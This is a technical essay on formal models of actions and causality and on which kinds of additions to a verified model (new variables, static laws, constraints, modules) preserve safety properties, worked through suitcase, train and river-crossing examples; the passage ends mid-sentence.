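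A verifier can avoid running the uniqueness test directly if the theory is definite. Giunchiglia and colleagues call a theory definite if, roughly, each rule has a single atomic fact or a contradiction on its left side and only finitely many rules share the same left side. They prove that the explained interpretations of such a theory are exactly those that satisfy an ordinary set of formulas called the completion, which states that each fact holds if and only if the right side of at least one of its rules holds. In their example of boxes that people move between locations, the completion implies that a box is at a location after a step exactly if someone moved it there, or if it was already there and nobody moved it. This has the same form as Reiter's axiom. Adding a rule before completion gives a fact another possible cause, but adding a sentence afterwards can cause the same problem as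 the late kick.

In Ji's version, the laws can change during a run. His example is the software around an AI agent, which may load a new tool while the agent is working. The laws already in force determine whether the tool can be loaded and what loading it directly changes, but the new module's static laws apply to the resulting state. Loading a tool can therefore change an existing variable even if no old law connects the two.

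### Additions that withdraw nothing

Some new facts should be safe to add even in a nonmonotonic formalism. *Restricted Monotonicity* (Lifschitz, 1993) considers families of problems whose parameters represent possible assumptions about the domain. Each added assumption leaves fewer domains to consider, so more conclusions are true in all of them. A satisfactory formalization should therefore lose no conclusions when someone adds such assumptions. Lifschitz calls this property restricted monotonicity and argues that researchers should verify it for the solutions they propose.

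Adding an observation can rule out possibilities without withdrawing a conclusion. Suppose the case starts closed with latch 1 down, and nobody knows the position of latch 2. After `toggle1`, the original suitcase model allows two states, and in both of them latch 1 is up and the case is closed. If someone then reports that latch 2 was up at the start, that rules out one of the two states. Everything that held in both still holds in the remaining one, and the model now also implies that both latches are up. A new causal law may not preserve earlier conclusions, because it can add a possibility, as the kick rule did.

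In a causal theory, whether an added observation can withdraw a conclusion depends on how the modeller writes it. The modeller can record that the case was seen open with the rule $\bot \Leftarrow \neg\mathit{open}$, where $\bot$ is a contradiction. If a candidate result has the case closed, the reduct contains a contradiction and the candidate fails. For every other candidate, the reduct is the same as before. A rule of this form can therefore remove explanations but never create them. Writing the observation as $\mathit{open} \Leftarrow \top$ would instead make it a causal law that supplies a cause for the case being open.

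Under restricted monotonicity, a conclusion can survive a new observation and still be useless. Suppose the theory of the kick contains only the inertia rule, and somebody sees the case open after a kick. Adding this observation as a constraint rules out the closed result, and the open result has no cause, so no explained interpretation is left. Every conclusion then holds trivially, including the conclusion that the case is closed. The lack of any possible outcome is a sign that a law is missing. Repairing the theory requires adding a law, which can withdraw old conclusions.

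In *Monotonicity and Persistence in Preferential Logics*, Engelfriet asked more generally which sentences can be added to any theory without withdrawing a conclusion, and which conclusions survive any addition. His results cover logics that, like circumscription, draw conclusions only from the interpretations that are minimal under some ordering. When a modeller circumscribes a property $P$, adding a sentence withdraws no conclusions if every mention of $P$ in it falls under an odd number of negations, as in "$k$ is not a bridge". In finite domains, a conclusion survives any addition if every mention of $P$ in it falls under an even number of negations, including zero, as in "$k$ is a bridge".

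An added fact can force the modeller to withdraw the conclusion "there is no bridge". The same is true of "nothing opens the case", if the modeller reached it by minimising the things that open the case. Safety arguments have to exclude every cause of the bad outcome, so they often depend on claims like these.

A sentence that is safe to add can still be informative. In one of McCarthy's examples, the only stated fact is that A or B is a block. Under circumscription, it follows that there is exactly one block, but not whether it is A or B. Adding that A is not a block preserves this conclusion and also implies that B is the block. Some sentences may be safe to add to a particular theory but not to every theory. The direct test is whether each minimal interpretation of the enlarged theory was already minimal before the addition, but Engelfriet considered this hard to check and left finding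 a simple criterion to further research.

### McDermott's objection

Some researchers doubted that repairing logic in this way was worthwhile. In 1978, Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write down common-sense knowledge in first-order logic. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) traces this effort to McCarthy's work and explains that it appealed to researchers because they could study what people know without committing to a particular computer program. McDermott had been part of the movement himself. Reichgelt (1987), who reviewed the paper before it appeared, lists him with Hayes and McCarthy among those who had held the logicist position.

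McDermott objected that not much interesting reasoning is deductive. If an inference is a deduction, logic determines whether it is correct, and the axioms can be written without describing the program that uses them. If it isn't, someone also has to specify what the reasoner does with the axioms, so the knowledge can't be kept separate from the program. Nonmonotonic logics were meant to solve this problem, but McDermott found them disappointing.

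He had good evidence for this in the Yale shooting problem, which he had published with Steve Hanks. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a target. The only causal law is that firing a loaded gun kills the target. Suppose a modeller uses circumscription to minimise changes. In the expected history, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the one change is the target's death. In another history, the one change is that the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, without any cause, and the target survives. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both histories are minimal, and the theory doesn't imply that the target dies.

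The published replies mostly did not defend the idea that reasoning is deduction. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott's observations but objected to giving up the attractions of the logicist method along with the idea that reasoning is deduction. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, began by asking what logicism was supposed to be. Hewitt (1986), in a draft reply titled *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, called McDermott's critique valuable but somewhat superficial.

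In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy conceded that he thought Hayes's project was on the wrong track, because it based the whole formalism on regions of space and time that most everyday reasoning about physics doesn't need, and that it was not obvious how to set up a general logical framework instead. But he did not give up on logic. His draft *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) has an appendix with axioms by Lifschitz that treat the shooting problem in terms of causes.

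Formalisms that require causes solve the shooting problem. In Reiter's approach, no listed action unloads the gun, so it stays loaded through the wait under the successor state axiom. In a causal theory, the history in which the gun becomes unloaded fails the uniqueness test because no rule causes it to be unloaded. The shooting problem therefore counts against minimising changes, not against nonmonotonic reasoning as a whole.

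McDermott's broader point still applies to the claim that a model's laws are complete. His doubts about logic don't affect a verifier's proof, because the proof is deductive, but the laws don't imply their own completeness. Support for that assumption has to come from what engineers know about latches and springs, and from how hard they have looked for anything else that opens the case.

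## Which additions break which verified properties

The proof that the suitcase never opens assumed that nothing in the model changes `open`. Suppose an inspector reports that some suitcases of this make contain a spring, which throws the lid open as soon as both latches are up. Nobody has looked inside this one. The modeller therefore adds a yes-or-no variable, `spring`, which may start with either value and which no action changes, and one static law:

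$$\mathit{up1} \wedge \mathit{up2} \wedge \mathit{spring} \ \text{ causes } \ \mathit{open}$$

Lifschitz's *From C-Believed Propositions to the Causal Calculator* gives Lin's original suitcase axiom, which has the same form without the third condition. The extra variable here lets the model represent whether the spring exists.

### Where the old proof fails

Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations of values. The static law rules out the one in which both latches are up, the spring is present and the case is closed, leaving 15 admissible states.

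The new variable does no damage without the law. If nothing connected `spring` to the rest of the model, the reachable states would be the old A to D, once with a spring and once without, and the case would be closed in all eight. The law matters because it gives an open case a second possible explanation. Either the case was open already, or the latches and the spring make it open now. Compiling the laws again gives this formula in place of $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$:

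$$\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open} \vee (\mathit{up1}' \wedge \mathit{up2}' \wedge \mathit{spring}')$$

Without a spring, this reduces to the old formula, and the toggles again reach only A, B, C and D. The table shows the model with a spring and marks the corresponding states with a plus sign. D+ is missing because the law rules out that combination.

| State | Latch 1 | Latch 2 | Case | `toggle1` leads to | `toggle2` leads to |
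|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ (start) | down | down | closed | B+ | C+ |
| B+ | up | down | closed | A+ | **H+** |
| C+ | down | up | closed | **H+** | A+ |
| E+ | down | down | open | F+ | G+ |
| F+ | up | down | open | E+ | H+ |
| G+ | down | up | open | H+ | E+ |
| H+ | up | up | open | G+ | F+ |

All seven states are reachable from A+, and the case is open in four of them. Including the four reachable states that have no spring, there are 11 reachable states.

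The old invariant, "the case is not open", is still true in both starting states and still excludes every bad state, but it fails the third check, consecution. Seven admissible states satisfy the invariant, and each allows two toggles. Of these 14 steps, 12 lead to another closed state. The other two, in bold, raise one latch when the other is already up and there is a spring. In B+, for example, `toggle2` makes `up2` true while inertia keeps `up1` and `spring` true, so the right-hand side of the new formula is true and the case opens.

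B+ is reachable, so the failed check exposes a real violation. The shortest counterexample has two steps, `toggle1` and then `toggle2`. Lowering the latches afterwards doesn't close the case, because no law closes it. G+ therefore violates the weaker specification discussed earlier, that the case is never open while latch 1 is down, so the extension breaks that specification too.

### The same fact as a constraint

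Suppose the modeller instead records the inspector's finding as a constraint that no state has both latches up, a spring present and the case closed. Giunchiglia and colleagues write such constraints with the keyword "never". Like the earlier constraint that recorded an observation, this one rules out states but does not cause any variable to take a value.

As a statement about single states, the constraint is equivalent to the static law. It rules out the same combination and leaves the same 15 admissible states. The models differ in what happens when someone in B+ toggles latch 2. Latch 2 goes up, and the result has to avoid the forbidden combination. It could do so in three ways:

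- The case could open, but the constraint doesn't cause that, and neither does the toggle.
- Latch 1 could drop, but nothing causes that either.
- The spring could vanish, which also has no cause.

Leaving all three variables unchanged would produce the forbidden combination, and each candidate contains a change without a cause, so the action has no successor. The same is true of `toggle1` in C+. With a spring, the only reachable states are A+, B+ and C+.

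| Model | Admissible states | Reachable states | Reachable with the case open | Can someone always raise both latches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| New variable only | 16 | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| New variable and static law | 15 | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| New variable and constraint | 15 | 7 | 0 | Only without a spring |

The safety property holds under the constraint, and the old invariant still proves it. But the plan to raise both latches can now fail, because its second step is impossible if there is a spring.

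A third treatment is to let the action succeed and choose whichever results change as little as possible. All three escapes above are then allowed, because each makes one change beyond the toggle itself and none of these changes includes another. Raising latch 2 might therefore open the case, drop latch 1 or remove the spring. *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (McCain and Turner, 1995) keeps the preference for minimal change but also requires every change to have a cause. With the static law, this leaves only the result in which the case opens.

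### Indirect effects and implicit preconditions

The ramification problem is the task of working out an action's indirect effects from general laws. The qualification problem is the corresponding task for the conditions that make an action possible. McCarthy connects both to elaboration tolerance, saying that a good solution to the ramification problem should accept added effects, and one to the qualification problem added preconditions.

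The same sentence about the suitcase can raise either problem. It gives the second toggle an indirect effect if it is written as a static law, and an implicit precondition (the other latch must be down or the spring absent) if it is written as a constraint. McCain and Turner show that causal laws can express both kinds of information, but the modeller has to decide which kind a given fact is.

Some facts are best treated as preconditions. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe boxes that people move between locations, with a constraint that two boxes are never in the same place. With two boxes and three locations, this leaves six of the nine possible arrangements. The constraint also implies, without separate blocking laws, that nobody can move both boxes to the same location at once and that a box can enter an occupied location only if the box already there moves too. If the locations were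 slippery shelves and an arriving box pushed the old one off, the constraint would still be true, but the modeller would need a causal law that moves the old box. A verified claim such as "box 2 stays put unless someone moves it" would then fail.

A modeller who gets stuck may also switch from one reading to the other without thinking about safety. *Reasoning about actions with EL ontologies with temporal answer sets* (Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré, 2021) combines a theory of actions with an ontology, a set of general statements about categories. In its example, the ontology implies that anyone who teaches a course is a teacher. Mathematics is a course, and an action records that John teaches it. If the action doesn't also record that John is a teacher, it has no consistent result. Adding a causal law that makes John a teacher under those conditions repairs the action. The paper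 adds such laws for each general statement in the ontology, so that actions produce states consistent with it.

This makes the model more useful, but it can break a safety property. Suppose teachers can access pupils' records, and a verifier has proved that John never becomes a teacher. The proof may succeed in the unrepaired model only because the action that would make him a teacher has no result. If so, the repair supplies the missing result, and the property no longer holds.

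The only way to tell which reading of the spring is correct is to watch someone operate the latches on the real suitcase. If they push up the second latch and the lid flies open, the fact is a causal law. If the latch won't move, the fact is a precondition. Photographs of the suitcase can't distinguish the two models, because both allow the same individual states. A safety engineer has a good reason to run the test, because the constraint produces the reassuring answer.

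A missing result can also be hard to notice. Ji describes a policy module that someone loads into the software around an AI agent. The existing model's one variable records whether the task is finished, and the module adds only the constraint that the task is not finished. If the task is already finished, no blocking law forbids loading the module, yet loading it has no successor state, because leaving the task finished violates the constraint and nothing causes it to become unfinished. The module never sets the variable, so a reviewer who looked only for laws that change old variables would miss the problem.

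A search for bad results finds nothing here, as with the kick added after compilation. Ji shows that the separate problem of deciding whether an action has any successor is NP-complete for his finite models, so no known method solves it quickly in every large case. Deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still.

Adding a law that blocks an action can leave a safety proof intact even though the real system is unsafe. Suppose a controller lets a train roll until it is one marker from the end of the track, then brakes. A verifier combines the train and controller in one model and proves that the train never reaches the end. An engineer later adds a law that the brake doesn't work when air pressure is low. When pressure is low, the combined model now has no next step from one marker before the end, because braking is the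 only thing the controller does there. The proof still passes because the modeled train can't reach the end, but a real train would keep rolling. To capture this, the model needs a law that a moving train keeps moving unless something stops it, and adding that law breaks the proof.

### What each kind of addition can break

The examples so far involve three properties. "Never bad" stands for any safety property. "The plan is executable" means that, from every possible starting state, each action in a fixed plan has at least one result when its turn comes, whatever the earlier actions led to. "The goal is reachable" means that some run from some starting state ends in a goal state.

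The table below applies when the modeller adds each fact before compiling the laws, and the bad states, plan and goal involve only the old variables and actions. "Holds" means the addition can never break the property. "Can fail" means some additions of that kind break it.

| Addition | Never bad | The plan is executable | The goal is reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused variable, such as the colour of the case | Holds: the old variables change as before | Holds: no action gains a condition | Holds: the old route still exists |
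| A derived variable, such as a lamp that is lit exactly when both latches are up | Holds: no old law depends on the lamp | Holds: the lamp has exactly one value in every state | Holds: the same route exists, with a lamp along the way |
| A new effect of an old action on an old variable | Can fail: `toggle1` might now open the case | Can fail: the effect may remove a condition that a later action needs | Can fail: if each toggle knocks the other latch down, both are never up |
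| A static law that sets an old variable | Can fail: the spring opens the case | Can fail: an open case stops the plan if toggling requires a closed one | Can fail: with a spring, both latches can't be up on a closed case |
| A blocking law | Holds: it only removes steps | Can fail: the plan may use a step that it removes | Can fail: every route may use such a step |
| A new action | Can fail: a kick may open the case | Holds: the plan doesn't use it, and the old actions work as before | Holds: the old route still exists |
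| A larger set of starting states | Can fail: the case may start open | Can fail: the plan's first action may be impossible in a new starting state | Holds: the old starting states remain |
| A new observation that rules out starting states | Holds: the remaining runs were already in the model | Holds: the plan has fewer starting states to cover | Can fail: the only starting states that led to the goal may be gone |

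A constraint without causal force belongs with the blocking laws, since it can only remove results or starting states.

The first and last columns are opposites because a goal is reachable exactly when the safety property that no run reaches it is false. An addition that only removes runs can't introduce a bad one, but it can remove the last run that reaches the goal. The reverse is true of an addition that only adds runs. Effects and static laws can add and remove runs at once. For example, the spring replaces the step from B to D, where the case is closed, with a step from B+ to H+, where it is open.

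A row marked "can fail" includes many harmless additions along with harmful ones. For example, a new effect that only closes the case can't make it open, so an engineer who knows this doesn't have to discard the safety property. The type of addition isn't enough to show that it's harmless, so someone has to check which variable the effect changes and in which direction.

An observation can also restore a property. If someone opens the lining of the suitcase and finds no spring, that rules out A+ as a starting state. The model with the static law then has four reachable states, all closed, and "the case is never open" is true again.

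The two rows with no failures depend on details that a modeller can easily get wrong. In the language of Giunchiglia and colleagues, each variable needs its own declaration of inertia. Suppose a modeller adds the suitcase's colour, which can be red or blue, and forgets the declaration. Then no law causes the colour to be red or blue after a step, so every result fails the uniqueness test for causal theories, and the model loses every step, including the one that moves the suitcase from A to B. Any safety property that is true at the start now holds because nothing can happen afterwards, and no plan with at least one action is executable.

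The row for a new action applies only if nobody performs that action while the plan is under way. If toggling requires a closed suitcase, a bystander who kicks the suitcase open between two toggles can make the rest of the plan impossible. Modeling this requires allowing for other people's actions between the plan's steps.

A single English sentence often combines several rows, as in the elaboration that puts an oar on each bank. Amarel's plan then fails at the first crossing, which carries two cannibals, but the goal can still be reached in 13 crossings, including two to fetch the oar from the far bank.

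In April 2003, McCarthy added another elaboration, in which a person who has rowed twice is too tired to row again. This needs a variable that counts each person's turns and a blocking law that prevents rowing once the count reaches two. If one person rows on each crossing, Amarel's plan is no longer executable, because eight of its 11 crossings carry only cannibals and the three cannibals can row only six times in total.

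A different plan with 11 crossings still reaches the goal. A missionary and a cannibal cross first, and the missionary rows back. This leads to the same position as the first two crossings of Amarel's plan. At the end, when one cannibal is left on the starting bank, a missionary goes back for him instead of another cannibal. Only four crossings now carry cannibals without a missionary, and the six travellers can share the 11 turns so that nobody rows more than twice. The original proof that no missionary gets eaten still holds under both elaborations, because the travellers' positions change only in ways that the original model already allowed.

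### When a certain plan becomes a probable one

In another of McCarthy's elaborations, a cannibal alone in the boat has a 1/10 probability of stealing it. Amarel's plan always works in the original puzzle, but here we can ask how likely a given plan is to succeed.

A cannibal brings the boat back alone on the second, fourth, eighth and tenth crossings of that plan. If each of these trips carries its own independent risk, the plan succeeds only if four separate thefts all fail to happen:

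$$0.9^4 = 0.81 \times 0.81 = 0.6561$$

Adding one fact therefore reduces the probability of success from 1 to about 0.656. In the table's terms, the theft is a new effect of an old action. The goal is still reachable, since everyone gets across in a run without a theft, but the plan is no longer executable in every run, because a stolen boat strands the next group. The safety property that no missionary gets eaten still holds throughout the plan, because a thief's departure can only lower the number of cannibals on a bank and so can't cause them to outnumber the missionaries there.

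In the plan for tired rowers, a missionary makes the second and tenth crossings, so a cannibal is alone only on the fourth and eighth, and the probability of success rises to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. No plan has a higher probability of success if each lone trip carries its own risk, because every solution requires a cannibal to cross alone at least twice. Every solution passes through a position in which all three cannibals, and nobody else, are on the far bank with the boat. If two of them bring it back, they restore the previous position, so at some point one has to go alone. Every solution also reaches a position in which three missionaries and one cannibal are on the far bank with the boat. If one missionary returns, alone or with the cannibal, the cannibals outnumber him when he lands. If two missionaries return, they undo the previous crossing, so at some point the cannibal has to go alone.

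McCarthy, however, writes that the probability to infer is 0.9. He also observes that cannibals have to be alone in the boat several times, and suggests a formula stating that probabilities are independent by default. These remarks are inconsistent if each trip carries an independent risk. A probability of 0.9 requires a single draw for the whole journey, such as a 1/10 chance that all the cannibals are thieves and a 9/10 chance that none of them is.

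McCarthy says the language must be able to distinguish the probability that a cannibal steals the boat on a particular occasion from the probability that he is a thief who always steals boats when alone. If each cannibal independently has a 1/10 chance of being a habitual thief, the probability of losing the boat depends on how many different cannibals travel alone. A thief would take the boat on his first lone trip, so a cannibal who returns it once can be trusted with it again.

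In an 11-crossing solution, at least two cannibals have to travel alone. The one who rows back on the fourth crossing stays on the starting bank until after the eighth, so a different cannibal has to row back on the eighth. The best possible result is therefore 0.81, and Amarel's plan achieves it if the same two cannibals make all four lone trips.

Two extra crossings improve the odds. After the sixth crossing, there are two missionaries and two cannibals on the starting bank, and one of each on the far bank. The cannibal who has already returned the boat crosses with a missionary, and the missionary comes back with the cannibal who was already there. The numbers on each bank are the same as before, but the cannibal who returned the boat before is now on the far bank and can make the second lone trip.

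| Plan | Separate risk on each lone trip | Each cannibal may be a habitual thief | One draw for the whole journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amarel's plan | 0.656 | 0.81 at best | 0.9 |
| Missionaries make the second and tenth crossings | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| The same, with two extra crossings to swap cannibals | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sentence "the probability is 1/10" thus doesn't determine how likely a plan is to succeed, or even which plan is best. The swap wastes two crossings on the first reading, but on the second it nearly halves the risk of failure, from 19% to 10%.

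A later fact can also overturn a default assumption of independence. If someone learns that the cannibals have agreed among themselves whether to steal the boat, the estimated chance that Amarel's plan succeeds rises from 0.656 to 0.9. The earlier estimate was too cautious because a single theft is enough to ruin the crossing. When harm requires several failures together, assuming independence can instead make a system look safer than it is. If a train has two brakes and each fails with probability 1/10, independence puts the chance of losing both at 1/100. If the engineer then adds a variable for an air supply that both brakes share, that chance could be as high as 1/10, even though each brake still fails with probability 1/10.

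## Additions that provably leave verified properties intact

A modeller can sometimes prove that an addition leaves old results intact without revisiting the old proofs. Adding the suitcase's colour is an easy case, because nothing connects the colour to the latches or the lid. Less obvious additions need a test. Passing the strictest tests guarantees that everything the old model implied about the old variables still holds, while passing the loosest guarantees this only for the model's safety properties.

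### Extensions that prove nothing new

Let $T_1$ be a set of sentences and $T_2$ a set that contains $T_1$ and uses some new symbols. $T_2$ is a conservative extension of $T_1$ if every sentence in the vocabulary of $T_1$ that $T_2$ proves also follows from $T_1$. Classical logic is monotonic, so $T_2$ also proves everything that $T_1$ proves, and the two theories have the same theorems in the vocabulary of $T_1$.

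Requiring a larger theory to prove nothing new about the old variables guards against contradiction, because a contradictory theory proves everything, as happened when the modeller added the kick after compiling the axioms. If $T_1$ is consistent, any conservative extension of it is too.

An extension $T_2$ of $T_1$ is conservative if every interpretation that satisfies $T_1$ can be made to satisfy $T_2$ by adding values for the new symbols. To see why, suppose $T_2$ proves a sentence $p$ that contains only old symbols. Then $p$ is true in each enlarged interpretation. Since the values of the new symbols can't affect $p$, it is also true in every interpretation that satisfies $T_1$, so $T_1$ already implied $p$.

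The simplest conservative extensions are definitional, which means that they add a symbol along with a definition in terms of old ones. An indicator lamp on the suitcase could have the definition

$$\mathit{lit} \leftrightarrow \mathit{up1} \wedge \mathit{up2}.$$

Suppose a new variable `lit` is defined as true exactly when both latches are up. In every state, exactly one value of `lit` satisfies this definition. A verifier can translate any claim about the lamp back into the old vocabulary. For example, "the lamp is never lit while latch 1 is down" becomes "the latches are never both up while latch 1 is down", which is true by logic alone. The definition must use only old symbols, because a sentence such as $\mathit{lit} \leftrightarrow \neg\mathit{lit}$ would contradict itself.

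The spring shows what this test can't detect. Suppose the modeller keeps the old compiled axioms, under which each toggle has a result in every situation, and adds the spring's law as an ordinary implication:

$$\mathit{up1} \wedge \mathit{up2} \wedge \mathit{spring} \rightarrow \mathit{open}$$

Adding the new sentence gives a conservative extension, since making `spring` false satisfies it in every old interpretation. The theorem that the case never opens therefore survives. But the enlarged theory also proves that there is no spring, even though the inspector reported that there might be one. Someone can raise both latches, and the old axioms imply that the case then stays closed, while the new sentence implies that a spring would open it. If somebody later finds the spring, adding that fact produces a contradiction.

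If the modeller recompiles the laws instead, the new theory no longer contains $\mathit{open}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{open}$, so it isn't an extension of the old one. The test is then whether the two compiled theories prove the same sentences in the old vocabulary. With the spring they don't, because only the old theory proves that the case stays closed.

### Two rivers

In one of McCarthy's elaborations of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, two groups cross the same river, too far apart to interact. He wanted the theory of both groups to be a conservative extension of the theory of each, a property he called conjunctivity.

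He also wanted the work and the proof length for both sites to be the sum of the amounts for each site alone, plus a small constant. For $N$ identical sites, a reasoner should solve one and need only a constant amount of extra reasoning to cover the rest. A naive search takes far more work. With Amarel's 32 states at each site, two sites have $32^2 = 1{,}024$ joint states, and there are 705,432 ways to interleave two plans of 11 crossings each.

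A theorem by the logician William Craig explains why separate proofs should be enough. Amir (2000), in *(De)Composition of Situation Calculus Theories*, uses it to analyse theories built from loosely connected parts. If $\alpha$ implies $\beta$, then some sentence $\gamma$ contains only symbols that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ share, and

$$\alpha \vdash \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma \vdash \beta.$$

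Let $K$ and $L$ describe the two crossings with yes-or-no variables and no symbols in common. Suppose that together they prove a sentence $p$ about the first crossing. Then $L$ implies $K \rightarrow p$, so there is a sentence $\gamma$, using only symbols common to both, such that $L$ implies $\gamma$ and $\gamma$ implies $K \rightarrow p$. Since there are no shared symbols, $\gamma$ must be either true or false. If $L$ is consistent, it can't imply a falsehood, so $\gamma$ is true and $K$ proves $p$ without $L$.

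In richer logics, two theories can conflict over how many objects exist. Suppose a modeller uses circumscription to conclude that the six travellers at one site are the only people who exist, and does the same for the other site. Joining the theories then either produces a contradiction or makes the travellers at one site the same people as those at the other. Amir avoids this by restricting such statements to the objects of one domain, so that each theory lists only its own objects.

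*Combining Narratives* (McCarthy and Costello, 1998) proposes a version of the situation calculus in which two narratives that don't interact can be consistently joined. Consistency is weaker than conservativeness, since a consistent addition can still settle questions about the old variables that the old theory left open.

Most parts of a real system interact a little. Amir adapts McCarthy and Costello's example of a father who stacks gold blocks in New York and a son who stacks silver ones in London. The son may ask for money, and the father may have to sell a block to send it. A modeller can write a theory of each person as if the other didn't exist, and describe the transfers in a third theory connected to the others through money and time.

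Amir also asks what has to be recomputed when two theories share a variable. In one example, a theory of moving blocks gains a theory of buying and selling them, and both have a variable for what is in a robot's hand. Buying a block puts it in the hand, so the old axiom that only picking up a block can do this has to change. Amir shows that the corresponding axioms for unshared variables can stay as they are, provided no constraints limit when actions are possible.

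This seems too generous when static laws link a shared variable to an unshared one. In the blocks theory, a block in the hand isn't on anything. If the robot buys a block that was on the table, the variable for what the block is on must also change, but the old axiom for that variable doesn't include buying. The modeller would have to recompute that axiom too, or allow the robot to buy only blocks that aren't on anything.

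### Modules that leave old behaviour alone

Ji gives conditions that apply directly to causal laws, so a modeller can check the conditions before compiling anything. In his formalism, an addition is a module with its own variables, laws and permitted starting values, and loading it is an action.

Here, a module is independent if it meets three conditions. First, it shares no variables or actions with the current description. Second, the old laws give the loading action no effects. Third, in every admissible state of the old model, the module has at least one permitted choice of starting values, and each choice is consistent with the module's static laws.

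Let $F$ be the old variables and $a$ an old action that doesn't load or unload anything. Let $s$ be an old state and $u$ a state of the extended model that agrees with $s$ on $F$. Ji proves that

$$\{\,v|_F : v \in \mathit{Succ}_{\text{new}}(u,a)\,\} = \mathit{Succ}_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

$\mathit{Succ}$ is the set of possible next states, and $v|_F$ is the state $v$ restricted to the old variables. The equation means that the action has the same possible results for the old variables as before.

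The proof uses the uniqueness test for causal theories. The old rules and the module's rules concern different variables, so a candidate state passes the test exactly when its old part and its module part each pass separately. The module part can always pass if its variables keep their previous values, so adding the module can't rule out an old result. It also can't add a new one, because the module has no rule that could explain it.

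Loading a module is also a step, and Ji treats it separately. After loading, the old variables may take any values that the old static laws and inertia allow without an action. This changes nothing for the original suitcase. But suppose the old model had the rule $\mathit{open} \Leftarrow \mathit{open}$, which lets the case come open for no stated reason, and each toggle also held the case shut. A verifier could prove that the case stays closed, because no toggle could open it. Loading a module about the weather could then open the case, because no toggle holds it shut during that step.

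A rule of the same form can make the order of loading matter. In Ji's example, one module adds a variable $x$ that starts false, with the rule $x \Leftarrow x$, and another adds an unrelated variable. If the module with $x$ loads first, $x$ may become true while the other module loads, but if it loads second, $x$ must be false at the end. Ji's theorem that both orders give the same results therefore requires, among other things, that static laws never set a variable that has inertia.

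Few useful modules share nothing with the rest of the model. An indicator lamp has to read the latches, for instance. Ji calls a module a read-only extension if it meets four conditions:

- Its static laws set only new "defined" variables, which have no inertia, and give each of them exactly one value whatever the other variables are. The laws must not be circular.
- Its action effects set only its own variables that do have inertia, and no old action ever sets one of these to true and false at once.
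- It blocks no old action.
- It has at least one permitted choice of starting values in every admissible old state.

The equation above holds for these modules too. Each rule in a module has one of that module's own variables on the left, so the rule can't explain a value of an old variable that previously had no explanation, and no new results appear. The conditions also ensure that the module's own variables can take consistent values alongside any old result, so no old results are lost.

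Both parts of the argument are necessary. Ji's policy module reads an old variable and never sets one, but it has no successor when someone loads it after the task is finished. The module shares that variable, so it isn't independent, and it adds a constraint, so it isn't read-only in Ji's sense.

The indicator lamp passes if the modeller writes both of its laws:

$$\mathit{up1} \wedge \mathit{up2} \ \text{ causes } \ \mathit{lit} \qquad\qquad \neg\mathit{up1} \vee \neg\mathit{up2} \ \text{ causes } \ \neg\mathit{lit}$$

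If the modeller forgets the law on the right, nothing causes the lamp to be off while a latch is down. A defined variable has no inertia, so the extended model has no admissible state with a latch down, and the lamp can't be loaded at the start.

The spring doesn't qualify as a read-only module, because its static law sets `open`, an old variable. Writing the same fact as a constraint doesn't help, since read-only modules can't add constraints either.

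An addition can fail the test and still be harmless. Suppose the lamp has inertia and a law that turns it on, but no law that turns it off, so it stays lit once it has been on. This breaks Ji's rule about static laws, but toggling the latches works exactly as before. The rule still matters, because if both latches are up and the lamp's permitted starting value is "off", the law conflicts with that value and nobody can load the lamp.

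### History variables and splitting sets

Program verification has long used additions that resemble read-only modules. The computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport gave conditions for adding a history variable, which records something about a run's past without affecting its future. Every original starting state must have a starting value for the variable, every original step must have a value for the variable after the step, and removing the variable from any new step must leave an original step.

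For the suitcase, let `bothUp` record whether the latches have ever been up together. It starts false and changes by the formula

$$\mathit{bothUp}' \leftrightarrow \mathit{bothUp} \vee (\mathit{up1}' \wedge \mathit{up2}').$$

Adding a history variable adds no behaviour, but it lets a verifier write conditions about the past as conditions on a single state, which is the form an inductive invariant needs. The variable also passes Ji's test if the modeller writes it as an effect of raising one latch while the other is up. If someone loads the variable partway through a run, it contains no record of earlier events. Unloading and reloading it also erases its record, because in Ji's formalism a reloaded module begins again from its starting values.

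Logic programming has a related idea, the splitting set, which Vladimir Lifschitz and Hudson Turner described in 1994. A set $U$ of variables splits a program if every rule that sets a variable in $U$ has only variables from $U$ in its conditions. A solver can work out the values in $U$ using those rules alone, then use the remaining rules for everything else.

The remaining rules can't create a new solution for $U$, but they can eliminate one if they have no solution that fits it. A splitting set thus provides only half of what Ji proves, though that half is enough for safety.

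Splitting sets still help when the spring is added. The old variables don't form a splitting set for the extended model, because a rule that sets `open` now has `spring` in its conditions. But no rule for the latches mentions the spring or the lid, so `up1` and `up2` form a splitting set on their own. A verified result that toggling one latch never moves the other therefore still holds. If people could toggle the latches only while the case was closed, the latches would depend on `open`, and this argument would fail.

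### No new runs

This suggests a weaker condition for safety properties, trace inclusion. Let $V$ be the set of old variables, and for a run $r$ of the extended model, let $r|_V$ be $r$ restricted to $V$. The extended model satisfies trace inclusion if, for every run $r$, $r|_V$ is a run of the old model.

Trace inclusion preserves every safety property over the old variables. Suppose the old model satisfies such a property and the extended model doesn't. Then the extended model has a finite forbidden run $r$. Whether a run is forbidden depends only on the old variables, so $r|_V$ is forbidden too. But by trace inclusion, $r|_V$ is a run of the old model, which has no forbidden runs. The proof doesn't use inductive invariants, so the result holds however the original property was verified.

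If an addition brings new actions, the new model can have runs that, restricted to the old variables, aren't runs of the original model. When someone repaints the suitcase, for example, the old variables stay the same for a step, but in the original model every step moves a latch. The usual solution is to let the old model repeat a state. This is harmless for properties that repeated states don't affect, such as "the case is never open", but "some latch moves at every step", which is a safety property of the original suitcase, becomes false when someone repaints it.

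A modeller can establish trace inclusion without listing any runs, by checking two things:

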